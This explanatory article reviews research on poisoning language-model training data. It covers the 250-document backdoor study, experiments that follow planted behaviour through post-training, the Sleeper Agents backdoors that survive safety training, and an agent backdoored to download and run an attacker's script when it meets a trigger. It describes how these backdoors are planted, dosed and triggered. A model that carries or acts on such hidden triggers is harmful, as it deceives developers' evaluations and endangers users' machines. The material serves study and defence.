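# How Few Published Documents Can Change What a Language Model Learns

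## How published text changes a language model

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers give it knowledge and habits by training it on a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, rather than by writing them in by hand. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, notes that this text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone who publishes online may contribute to a future model. Some people try to do so on purpose. A planted document is a text that somebody puts into training data to change what the model learns. Security researchers call it a poisoned document or poison sample, and the practice data poisoning, though the training procedure is the same whether a page comes from a saboteur or an honest advocate.

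In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 planted documents gave models of very different sizes the same hidden behavior. This is surprising because a model may train on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and one would expect a few hundred pages to have little effect among so many. How widely the result applies depends on what happens to a page between publication and a chatbot's answer, and on the kind of change being considered.

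### From a web page to a chatbot's answer

A web page enters the training process when a crawler, a program that downloads pages in bulk, copies it. Many training datasets start from Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots that has been growing since 2007. It had 100 snapshots, totaling petabytes of data, when *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) was published. Developers filter this data before training on it, and how they filter it can greatly affect a model's performance.

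Most commercial developers disclose little about that filtering. The Allen Institute for AI discloses nearly all of it for its Olmo 3 models, so we can trace what happens to a page. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Their filters removed spam and adult sites, non-English pages, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or internal repetition. That left 38.8 billion documents. The team then removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of the pool, and then near-copies, keeping only the most recently crawled version of each. It also cut long passages that recurred across pages. After deduplication, 9.7 billion documents remained.

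Deduplication reduces a text posted in a hundred identical copies to one document. The Olmo team then reintroduced some repetition. They used automatic classifiers to sort the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and drew more heavily on the better tiers. In their example, they discard the bottom 40% of a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. The number of times a model trains on a writer's pages therefore differs from the number of pages the writer published, and experiments in this field nearly always control the number of times the model trains on them. About three quarters of the final Olmo mix's 5.93 trillion tokens came from 3.15 billion web documents, which works out to about one in eighty of the documents crawled and about one in three of those that survived filtering and deduplication.

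The model then trains on this mix. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict each token in the corpus from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. At every position in the text, the model assigns some probability *p* to the token that follows. The penalty, or loss, is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. A gradient step averages this loss over a batch of text, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the average, and moves every parameter slightly in that direction. Pretraining consists of many thousands of these steps.

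The opening puzzle looks somewhat less strange when we consider a document's share of a single training step rather than of the whole corpus. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a run on roughly 96 billion tokens, with about 786,000 tokens per step, which works out to about 122,000 steps. If 250 documents were scattered at random through such a run, about one step in 490 would contain one. A document of 1,680 tokens would make up about 0.2% of the text in its step. That is still small, but it is about 122,000 times the document's share of the whole corpus.

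Some text changes a model's parameters more than other text. Tokens that the model already predicts well produce little loss and therefore little change. A page that pairs a rare phrase with a bizarre continuation produces a lot of loss, and if the phrase occurs nowhere else, no other page directly teaches the model a different continuation. Such an association is uncontested, while a contested claim is one that other training documents contradict. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on planted text before it learns a hidden behavior, but they leave the test to others.

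A pretrained model continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers make it into one by post-training, which covers supervised examples of good answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs earn rewards or penalties. Olmo 3 also has a phase between pretraining and post-training that uses 100 billion higher-quality tokens. More than a fifth of these come from the better part of the web crawl, so the model trains on some pages again. Fine-tuning is the more general term for any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, and researchers often use it to test planted documents without paying for a full pretraining run. Post-training can weaken what a model learned from a web page, or leave it in place. Finally, a company builds the model into a product. The *International AI Safety Report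 2026* (2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that adds a chat interface, content processing and web access.

Published text takes time to reach a finished model. Olmo 3's crawl data stopped at the end of 2024, and its makers described the finished models in a paper about a year later, in December 2025. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (April 2026) reports a model with crawl data up to October 2025, a lag of about six months.

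### Three things a model may have learned

People speak of documents "shifting" a model, and the word covers at least three different outcomes.

One such change is a triggered response, or backdoor, which is a learned behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a string of characters or a circumstance. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, the model switched from English to German after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of triggered tests in which the planted behavior appears. Researchers also test the model without the trigger, and with a similar-looking one, to check that the trigger causes the behavior and the model isn't switching to German at random. Ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include its trigger.

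Another outcome is a belief about the world. The word implies nothing about an inner life. It means that the model's answers treat some claim as true whenever the subject comes up, however the user phrases the question. Repetition clearly matters here. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts occurred in the training data of an earlier Olmo model with how reliably the model recalled them, and found a correlation of 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion tokens. The paper measured frequency on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 mentions to 20 goes with about the same gain as going from 10,000 to 20,000. (These were facts that occurred naturally in the data. Frequent facts probably differ from rare ones in other ways too, and a correlation cannot separate those out.)

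Models also forget. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a fact decays over the training steps after it encounters the fact, and that the model never learns the fact if the encounters are further apart than a threshold interval. This suggests that the number of documents is not all that matters. If the same 250 pages are spread through a corpus twenty times as long and the batch size stays the same, the gaps between them grow twentyfold. Larger batches offset some of this, and the paper found that they slow forgetting. Still, forgetting is one reason to doubt that a number established for a backdoor also holds for a factual claim. Another is that many claims are contested.

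The broadest outcome is a disposition, a general tendency in how the model responds, such as what it favors, how readily it refuses, or how it behaves when it has something to gain. A disposition needs no trigger and may appear in conversations far from the subject of the planted text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a modest example that borders on belief. Its experiments planted text in the form of public comments that favored one of two named entities. When planted text made up 0.1% of tokens, a very small pretrained model of 65 million parameters preferred the promoted entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model of the same size. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this 18.6-point gap to 7.4 points, and removed a larger share of the effect in larger models.

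These outcomes can overlap, since a trigger could in principle switch on a belief or a disposition. Evidence about one is still weak evidence about another. For example, a few hundred pages can make a model produce nonsense after a strange string, but this doesn't show that the same number could teach it that a medicine works.

### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can also repeat a page that played no part in its training, through a process called retrieval. While answering, the system searches the web and copies text from the results into the model's input, and the model uses that text to write its answer. The page changes the answer but not the model's parameters, so the effect normally disappears if the site's owner deletes the page or the user turns off web access. An effect of training lasts until the developer trains the model further or replaces it, even if the page no longer exists.

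NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Data poisoning requires control over some of the training data. NIST treats control over the documents and web pages that a system takes in at runtime as a separate capability, which it associates with indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process. People often confuse the two. When a chatbot repeats an article from last week, retrieval is a much more likely explanation than training, because a crawled page takes a long time to reach a released model.

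However, training and retrieval can act together. Anthropic points out that a page a model retrieves might contain the trigger for a backdoor. The page would then set off behavior the model learned in training.

### Count and share

A dose of planted text can be stated as a count, which is the number of planted documents, or as a share, which is the fraction of all training text that they make up. For documents of a given length in a given corpus, either figure determines the other, but the same number of these documents is a smaller share of a larger corpus.

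Souly and colleagues planted documents that averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. They trained each model in their main comparison on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This rule of thumb, called compute-optimal or Chinchilla-optimal training, is meant to produce the best model from a fixed amount of computation. A model with 600 million parameters therefore gets 12 billion tokens, and a model with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion. The 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the smaller corpus and 0.00016% of the larger.

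| Training corpus | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 20.7 trillion tokens (*JoyAI-LLM Flash*) | 0.000002% | about 12 million |

The right-hand column shows why large models used to look safer. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, and an influential 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues set that share at 0.1%. If an attack's success depends on the share, the number of documents an attacker needs grows in proportion to the corpus, and developers train bigger models on bigger corpora. A determined person with a text generator could plausibly produce seven thousand documents, but producing twelve million that all get through the filters would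 be much harder.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues could not have tested that assumption, because it used the same amount of training text for every size of model. A fixed share of the text was therefore also a fixed number of pages, and nobody could tell which one mattered. If the number matters, the conclusion reverses, because an attacker needs about the same number of planted pages as the corpus grows but has more places to insert them.

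The table's last row is well outside the range that Souly and colleagues tested. A corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens is about 80 times the size of the largest in their 250-document study. Developers now train models on far more data than the compute-optimal amount. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter in pretraining alone.

Some estimates are still given as a share of the training data. In slides from 2025, Vassilev of NIST put the amount that can cause failures at about 0.001% of the data, which would be some 1,500 documents of this length in the 260-billion-token corpus and more than 120,000 in the largest one. The number of documents needed may not be constant either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) compared models trained on planted gibberish or language switching with clean models of the same design,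 and found that sensitivity to planted text varies with model size and with how far training has progressed.

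## Pretraining experiments that fixed the number of planted documents

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich put the same number of planted documents into corpora of very different sizes, so that they could separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. Their main result comes from 72 models trained from scratch. Such runs are expensive, so they used existing models to study the order in which a model sees planted text, how long the effect lasts, and whether the same pattern holds in fine-tuning.

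### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text at random positions, giving twelve combinations of model and dose. Larger models always had larger corpora in these runs, so the team couldn't separate the effects of model size and corpus size. They therefore also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which added another twelve combinations. They ran all 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, because chance alone can change the result.

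The planted behavior was to produce gibberish after a trigger, as in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiment. Each planted document began as ordinary prose and switched to random tokens after the trigger.

Few attackers would want gibberish in particular, although Anthropic suggests that someone could put the trigger on a website to stop models from working with its contents. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. They couldn't have done that with a backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests, because a pretrained model hasn't learned to refuse anything and will continue a dangerous request with or without the trigger. Researchers have to finish post-training before they can tell whether that kind of backdoor exists.

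To measure it, the team used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss over the *n* tokens of a passage:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ )

If a model gives each token in a passage a probability of 1/20, the passage has a perplexity of 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Fluent text has a much lower perplexity than random tokens because most of its words are fairly predictable from the words before them.

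The team took 300 ordinary text openings that the models had not trained on. Each model continued them with and without the trigger, and the team measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations. The increase should be near zero in a model with no backdoor. The team judged the text noticeably worse once the increase passed 50 and counted anything above that as a success.

No model trained on 100 planted documents developed a reliable backdoor. With 250 or 500 documents, models of every size did, and the difference in perplexity with and without the trigger was above 200 at the end of training. The exact threshold for a reliable backdoor matters little, because this difference never rose in the runs with 100 documents and went far past the threshold in the others. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed low throughout.

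Anthropic published charts of how the effect developed in the runs with 250 documents. The approximate values below come from those charts, with training progress converted into the number of planted documents processed by that point.

| Model | Training text | Average gap between planted documents | Planted documents met before gibberish began | Perplexity increase late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
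| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 48 million tokens | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 160 million tokens | about 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 560 million tokens | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1.04 billion tokens | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The third column is surprising because models forget. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about a billion tokens of other text between one planted document and the next, over twenty times as much as the smallest model did. The backdoor could not have formed if the model had forgotten each document before the next one came. Larger models may retain more from each document, which would help offset the longer gaps.

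### How constant "near-constant" is

The largest model needed no more than 250 planted documents, which is hard to reconcile with the older view that their share of the corpus matters, not their number. The largest model's corpus is almost 22 times as big as the smallest model's, so on that view, if the smallest model needs 250 documents, the largest needs about 5,400.

The experiments are much less precise about the required number. They tested three doses, and 250 documents was the smaller of the two that worked. The true minimum for each model lies between 100 and 250, and it could differ between models by a factor of up to two and a half without changing which runs succeeded. In the charts for the two largest models, perplexity starts to climb after about 100 to 125 documents in some runs, so the failed runs may have ended just short of the number required.

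With 250 planted documents, perplexity began rising latest in the smallest model, which ended with about half the increase of the others. This seems to reflect the late start more than a lower limit on the effect, because with 500 documents the same model finished slightly above the two largest. The four curves nearly coincide at 500 documents, all rising steeply between about 25% and 55% of the way through training and ending at perplexity increases of roughly 355 to 460. "Near-constant" here therefore means that the number of documents needed stayed within a factor of about two while the amount of training text grew more than twentyfold, with no sign that larger models needed more.

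The runs with half and double the usual data give the clearest evidence about the effect of clean text, because the model stays the same. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after about 150 to 250 planted documents, whether it trained on half, all or twice the usual amount of data. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 100 to 200. But these runs cover only a fourfold range of text and stop at 40 tokens per parameter, while the larger Olmo 3 model trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. Over the full twentyfold range, model size and corpus size grew together, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that larger models learn from fewer examples. The number of planted documents needed could therefore have stayed constant partly because the effects of a larger model and a larger corpus cancelled out.

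It is also unclear whether documents are the right unit to count. The team didn't compare short planted documents with long ones, so the results could mean that an attacker needs 250 documents or that an attacker needs 420,000 tokens. Anthropic says that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could always make that page bigger. This assumes that the amount of text matters at least as much as the number of pages, which the team's next experiments give some reason to doubt.

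### Changing how planted text arrives

For these experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI published the code, many intermediate versions of each model and the internal state of the training algorithm, so other researchers can resume training partway through. The team resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from batch 71,000, about halfway through its 143,000 batches. Each batch contains 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

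They also changed the planted behavior to a switch from English to German. A model that switches languages must still write sensibly, unlike one that produces gibberish, so this behavior is closer to what a real attacker might want. It is also easy to score, and being more capable doesn't by itself give a model a better score.

The team varied the density of planted text within a batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch came up (every step, every second step or every fifth). They give the length of these runs as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another. Across shares that they put at 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many planted sequences the model had met so far. Runs with a lower share took longer to get there and went through more clean text on the way, but they reached about the same success rate at about the same count. (The densities and frequencies listed multiply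 out to between 2% and 50% of sequences, so the quoted range must either measure something narrower, such as tokens, or include other settings.)

Density made some difference. The model needed more planted sequences in total when the team packed more of them into each batch. The team's hypothesis about successive gradient steps is based on this finding. At 50% density, a thousand planted sequences are spread over about two batches and contribute to two gradient steps. At 10% density, they contribute to about ten, and each step starts from where the previous one left the model. Extra copies within a batch push that step more strongly toward the planted behavior, but they don't add another step.

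If this is right, the number of planted documents in the main experiment was partly a proxy for the number of training steps that included one. A few hundred documents scattered through a whole corpus will rarely land in the same batch, so the two numbers are nearly equal, and their effects can't be separated using the 72 models. The numbers would differ more if the planted documents were bunched together, which the team expects to be unusual in a realistic attack.

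A related experiment tested whether it matters how much clean text a model has already trained on. The team took versions of Pythia that had trained for 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and gave each up to ten batches of only planted text, using the same learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update moves the parameters). All three showed a high success rate after four batches, even though the last version had trained on four times as much clean text as the first. With Pythia's original learning rates, the number of batches needed was about the same, though the earliest version gave noisier results.

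Four full batches contain about 4,100 sequences, far more than 250. If the hypothesis about steps is correct, packing the sequences into so few batches probably inflated the number needed. Still, the difference shows that 250 is a figure for one behavior delivered in one way. The language switch followed a similar rule about counts, but the experiment doesn't show that 250 scattered documents would have produced it.

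### What further clean training does

The 72 models were trained on planted documents until the end of training, so none trained for long on clean text alone before its final test. In the Pythia experiments, once a model was switching to German on nearly every triggered prompt, the team trained it on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The rate of switching declined slowly.

How quickly the backdoor faded depended on how the planted text had been mixed into the training data, but the team found no clear pattern. One mixture's backdoor faded faster than another's at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three mixtures to compare, the team declined to draw a conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

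In another run they planted five full batches near the end of Pythia's schedule and then completed the schedule with clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same amount. However, the clean training lasted only 1,700 steps, about 1.2% of Pythia's pretraining, and a backdoor learned early in pretraining would have to last through much more clean text.

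Clean training weakened the backdoor but also made it more precise, which would help an attacker because a precise backdoor is harder to find by accident. Just after learning the language switch, the models sometimes switched for strings that merely resembled the trigger. This happened less as clean training went on, and near-trigger accuracy, the percentage of such lookalikes that leave the model's behavior unchanged, returned almost to 100%. The backdoor was also hard to detect with ordinary benchmarks, since a Pythia model with the backdoor scored within one percentage point of the original on each of eight standard tests.

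### The same question in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the team varied the amount of clean data by a factor of 100. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model from Meta that already refuses many harmful requests. They wanted the model to keep refusing them unless the trigger was present.

The training data combined ordinary questions and answers, harmful questions followed by refusals, and planted examples that each had a harmful question, the trigger and a harmful answer. The number of refusals matched the number of planted examples. For each combination of clean and planted data, the team ran five separate fine-tunings and reported the median. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had very little effect on the success rate, which depended almost entirely on the number of planted examples. The models still refused nearly all harmful requests without the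 trigger.

The team then looked for a formula that would summarize these results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries out many combinations of basic operations and keeps simple ones that fit the data. For Llama it produced

ASR = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^β)

where ASR is the attack success rate, *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of planted examples. With no planted examples, the exponent on *n* is −1 and success is close to zero. Each additional one shrinks the exponent by 14%. Once the exponent is near zero, the size of the dataset hardly matters, because any number raised to a power near zero is close to 1.

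Under the formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, so squaring the dataset's size adds only about five examples. The formula is the study's most exact statement of how constant the count is, and it shows slight growth. The corresponding formula for Pythia has no term for dataset size.

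These formulas are useful for their shape, but they shouldn't be used to predict how many planted examples are needed. Souly and colleagues warn that many different functions would fit equally well over the range they tested, and that small changes in the data or in the permitted operations can lead to a different one. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, through the company's public interface. With the constants as printed, the formula for that model predicts 80% success on the language switch with about 32 to 37 planted examples, but the actual runs needed between 50 and 90. Rounding in the printed constants could account for much of the gap.

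Those GPT-3.5-Turbo runs used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and all three sizes passed 80% within the same range of 50 to 90. The result for the largest size is the least certain because the team ran most of its doses only once. When they tried the harmful-request backdoor on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the amount of clean data again made little difference, though the model needed more planted examples than Llama had. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the team couldn't determine why.

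Other settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo by a factor of 16 raised the number of planted examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The number needed stays nearly constant as clean text increases, but it can vary with training settings even for the same model and behavior. Developers choose their own learning rates, and outsiders usually don't know them.

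Planted examples also worked best when the team spread them evenly through the training data. When the team put them all at the start and followed them with 100,000 clean examples, the success rate fell almost to zero. Examples at the very end worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but they failed when the learning rate decreased over the run, because the updates had become too small. Twenty examples could be enough at the beginning but too few at the end, and the team had no good explanation for this.

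### What the authors leave open

Souly and colleagues studied a narrow set of simple behaviors and say they don't know whether more complicated ones need more documents. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or get around a model's safety training than to plant gibberish. The models in the main experiment had at most 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will continue in larger ones.

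They also didn't put the 72 models through realistic post-training, so the main experiment doesn't show that a backdoor from 250 web pages would reach a finished chatbot. In a small test on other models, described in an appendix, the team took Pythia and GPT-3.5-Turbo models that had learned the language switch and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero, whether or not the team had first trained the model to follow instructions.

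This remedy directly opposed the planted behavior, so the test favored the defender more than a case where nobody knows what to look for. But real post-training is far longer and more varied. The test is too small to settle the matter, and the paper states that it does not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish.

Their conclusion that attacks become easier as models grow also depends on an attacker being able to get documents into the larger corpus. The team put the documents into the training data themselves and did not study how developers' data collection and filtering would affect an attacker's ability to do so. Anthropic similarly argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set, and much less by how many examples they needed.

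### Popular accounts

Many short accounts omit these limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* said that 250 documents suffice "regardless of model size", though it then gave the range of sizes. heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs* called the conclusion alarming and said that a fixed number of documents is enough for an attack. Journalists are not solely responsible for this, since a summary on the website of the Oxford group that worked with Souly and colleagues uses the phrase "regardless of model size or training data volume", and the paper's own abstract has similar wording.

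The phrase is accurate for the four model sizes and the amounts of text in the experiment. The study provides no evidence about commercial models that are much larger, train on far more text and go through extensive post-training. Readers could easily take the phrase as a claim about those models too.

The team found that backdoors weakened under further clean training, in some fine-tuning runs almost to nothing. They may well last long enough to cause harm, and a slow logarithmic decline could leave a usable backdoor for a long time. But the experiments don't support the idea that a few documents can corrupt a model permanently. A permanent backdoor would have to survive everything a developer later does to the model, and the team did not test that.

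The same simplification appears in technical writing. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, presents it as a general fact that data poisoning depends on the absolute number of planted documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful. It treats the result as making attacks on training data more plausible, but points out that making a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

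### Follow-up work in 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the main experiment on models above 13 billion parameters. Several studies from 2026 are relevant to parts of it, but most fixed the share of planted text or the size of the corpus, so they can't test whether the required number of planted documents stays constant as the corpus grows.

The closest test comes from fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of planted and clean examples separately across 161 runs, using a backdoor that makes an agent take a hidden extra action. Success again depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded. In the fitted formula for harmful requests, Llama needed about 30. The required number can therefore differ widely between experiments even when it doesn't depend on the share.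 The models, training methods and definitions of success also differ, so one can't attribute the whole gap to the behavior.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes an attempt to make an agent run a planted command. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, and at a fixed poisoning share of 0.1%, the attack worked better in larger models. The researchers also tried much smaller doses on a model with 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 planted documents, ten times the 250 used in the gibberish experiment, the finished agent produced the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run and was measured after full post-training, so it isn't directly comparable with the gibberish result. It is still a reason not to assume that 250 documents would be enough to plant more demanding behaviors.

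Two other studies measured different outcomes. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested planted public comments at three fixed shares and found that their effect on pretrained models stayed roughly stable from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* examines damage to a model's ordinary predictions and reports that perplexity on clean text rises approximately as a power of the planted share, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where Δ is the relative increase, ε is the share, and *C* and *a* change with model size and training time. A rule based on share can therefore describe general harm from bad data even if a rule based on count describes when a particular backdoor appears.

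## Experiments that followed planted documents through later training

Souly and colleagues tested their 72 models at the end of pretraining. To find out whether a planted behavior also survives post-training, researchers have to pretrain a model on a corpus with planted text, post-train it on clean data and test the result, which few groups have done.

### Four planted behaviors in small chat models

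Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to follow planted documents through later training, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with planted text making up 0.1% of the tokens. They then turned each model into a chatbot by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. The planted documents imitated chats in the formats of five other chatbots, because an attacker wouldn't know which format the developer would use.

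The team tried four behaviors, each in a separate set of models. Three had a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the text of the prompt (which could leak a company's confidential instructions), and complying with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger, and the model was supposed to favor one side of a comparison for every user who asked. Half of the 100 comparisons were between competing products, and half were factual questions where the planted answer was false.

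All of these except compliance with harmful requests persisted, which the team defined as the model still differing measurably from a clean one after both stages of post-training. Gibberish was the strongest effect, appearing on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, these models wrote as fluently as clean ones. The prompt-repeating backdoor worked better in larger models, where the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models. In the smallest model, the trigger extracted slightly less than the handwritten attack.

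The result for comparisons needs more caution. Planted text consistently increased the number of comparisons in which the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring the planted side than to one favoring the other side. This shows a bias between two prepared answers, but a model with that bias could still write something more balanced in an open-ended response. The planted text was also very repetitive. The team had 40 training questions for each comparison, or 4,000 in all, and a 0.1% share of the corpus is 100 million tokens. The model must therefore have trained on each short exchange hundreds of times, counting its versions in different chat formats.

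Compliance with harmful requests did not persist through post-training. Afterward, these models were no less safe than clean ones by the team's measure, although the trigger still changed their output, often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the behavior properly. They had trained the models on about 5% of the data the original developers used, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version.

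Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller doses, but only for the gibberish attack. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001% but not at 0.0001%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, those last two shares are 1 million and 100,000 tokens. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues came to 420,000 tokens, which falls between them, so the two results are roughly consistent on how much text a gibberish backdoor takes. The chats planted by Zhang and colleagues were much shorter, so the same number of tokens took more documents. Zhang and colleagues also show that a backdoor planted with not much more text can survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO. This is the best evidence that a backdoor like the one in the 250-document study could reach a finished chatbot, although commercial post-training is much more extensive than the training they used.

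### Sleeper Agents

The failure of the harmful-request backdoor contrasted with an earlier, better-known result. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave models from Anthropic's Claude family two kinds of backdoor and then put them through standard safety training. The backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

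However, Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning a model that had already finished pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data. Someone who publishes web pages has no access to that stage, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would have it. *Sleeper Agents* tests whether safety training removes a backdoor that a model has learned thoroughly, but not whether a small number of web pages could teach a model a backdoor that thoroughly.

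Differences between the models could also explain the different outcomes. Souly and colleagues note that the persistent backdoors were in larger models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and a hidden chain of thought. They consider this setup potentially more realistic than their own tests or those of Zhang and colleagues.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, extends the question to agents, models that act on a computer as well as answer questions. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the main runs, each model trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was planted.

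The team then trained each model to operate a command line, the text interface through which programmers control a computer. This had three stages, all on clean data:

- supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks, plus about 15,000 examples of safe answers;
- DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers chosen for safety;
- reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

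The planted behavior was to produce a command that would download a script from an attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time, and so decide later what the backdoor did on the user's machine. The team checked whether the agent's output contained the command but didn't run it. Instead, they used another language model to check a sample of the outputs, and it classified well over 90% of them as working commands.

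The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was a natural trigger, a type of file path that would already exist on some users' machines. With this one, the attacker wouldn't need to do anything after the model's release, because the user's own request would contain the trigger.

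The team tested each agent on about 1,000 triggered prompts, with 32 attempts at each. Pass@32 is the percentage of prompts on which at least one attempt produced the command, and Pass@1 is the percentage of all attempts that did. The table shows results at the end of post-training for the more effective of two document designs. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest values in parentheses.

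| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Natural | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Natural | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

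The researchers emphasize Pass@32 because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and an attacker might need only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but the success rate per attempt gives a very different impression. The largest agent produced the command on about half of all attempts with the natural trigger and on fewer than one in fifty with the rare string.

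Repeated attempts also help less than one would expect from the average success rate. In the best run with the rare string, 3.96% of attempts succeeded. If every prompt had the same chance *p* of success on each attempt, the expected Pass@32 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³², or about 73%, but the actual figure was 20%. The successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts, so an attacker who kept retrying an unsuitable prompt would usually get nothing.

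### How the backdoor changed during post-training

Post-training did very little to remove this backdoor, and supervised fine-tuning made it visible. In the largest model, average Pass@32 for the rare string was 0.4% after pretraining, 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 13.8% after DPO and 10.5% after reinforcement learning. For the natural trigger, it was 30.2%, 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% at the same stages.

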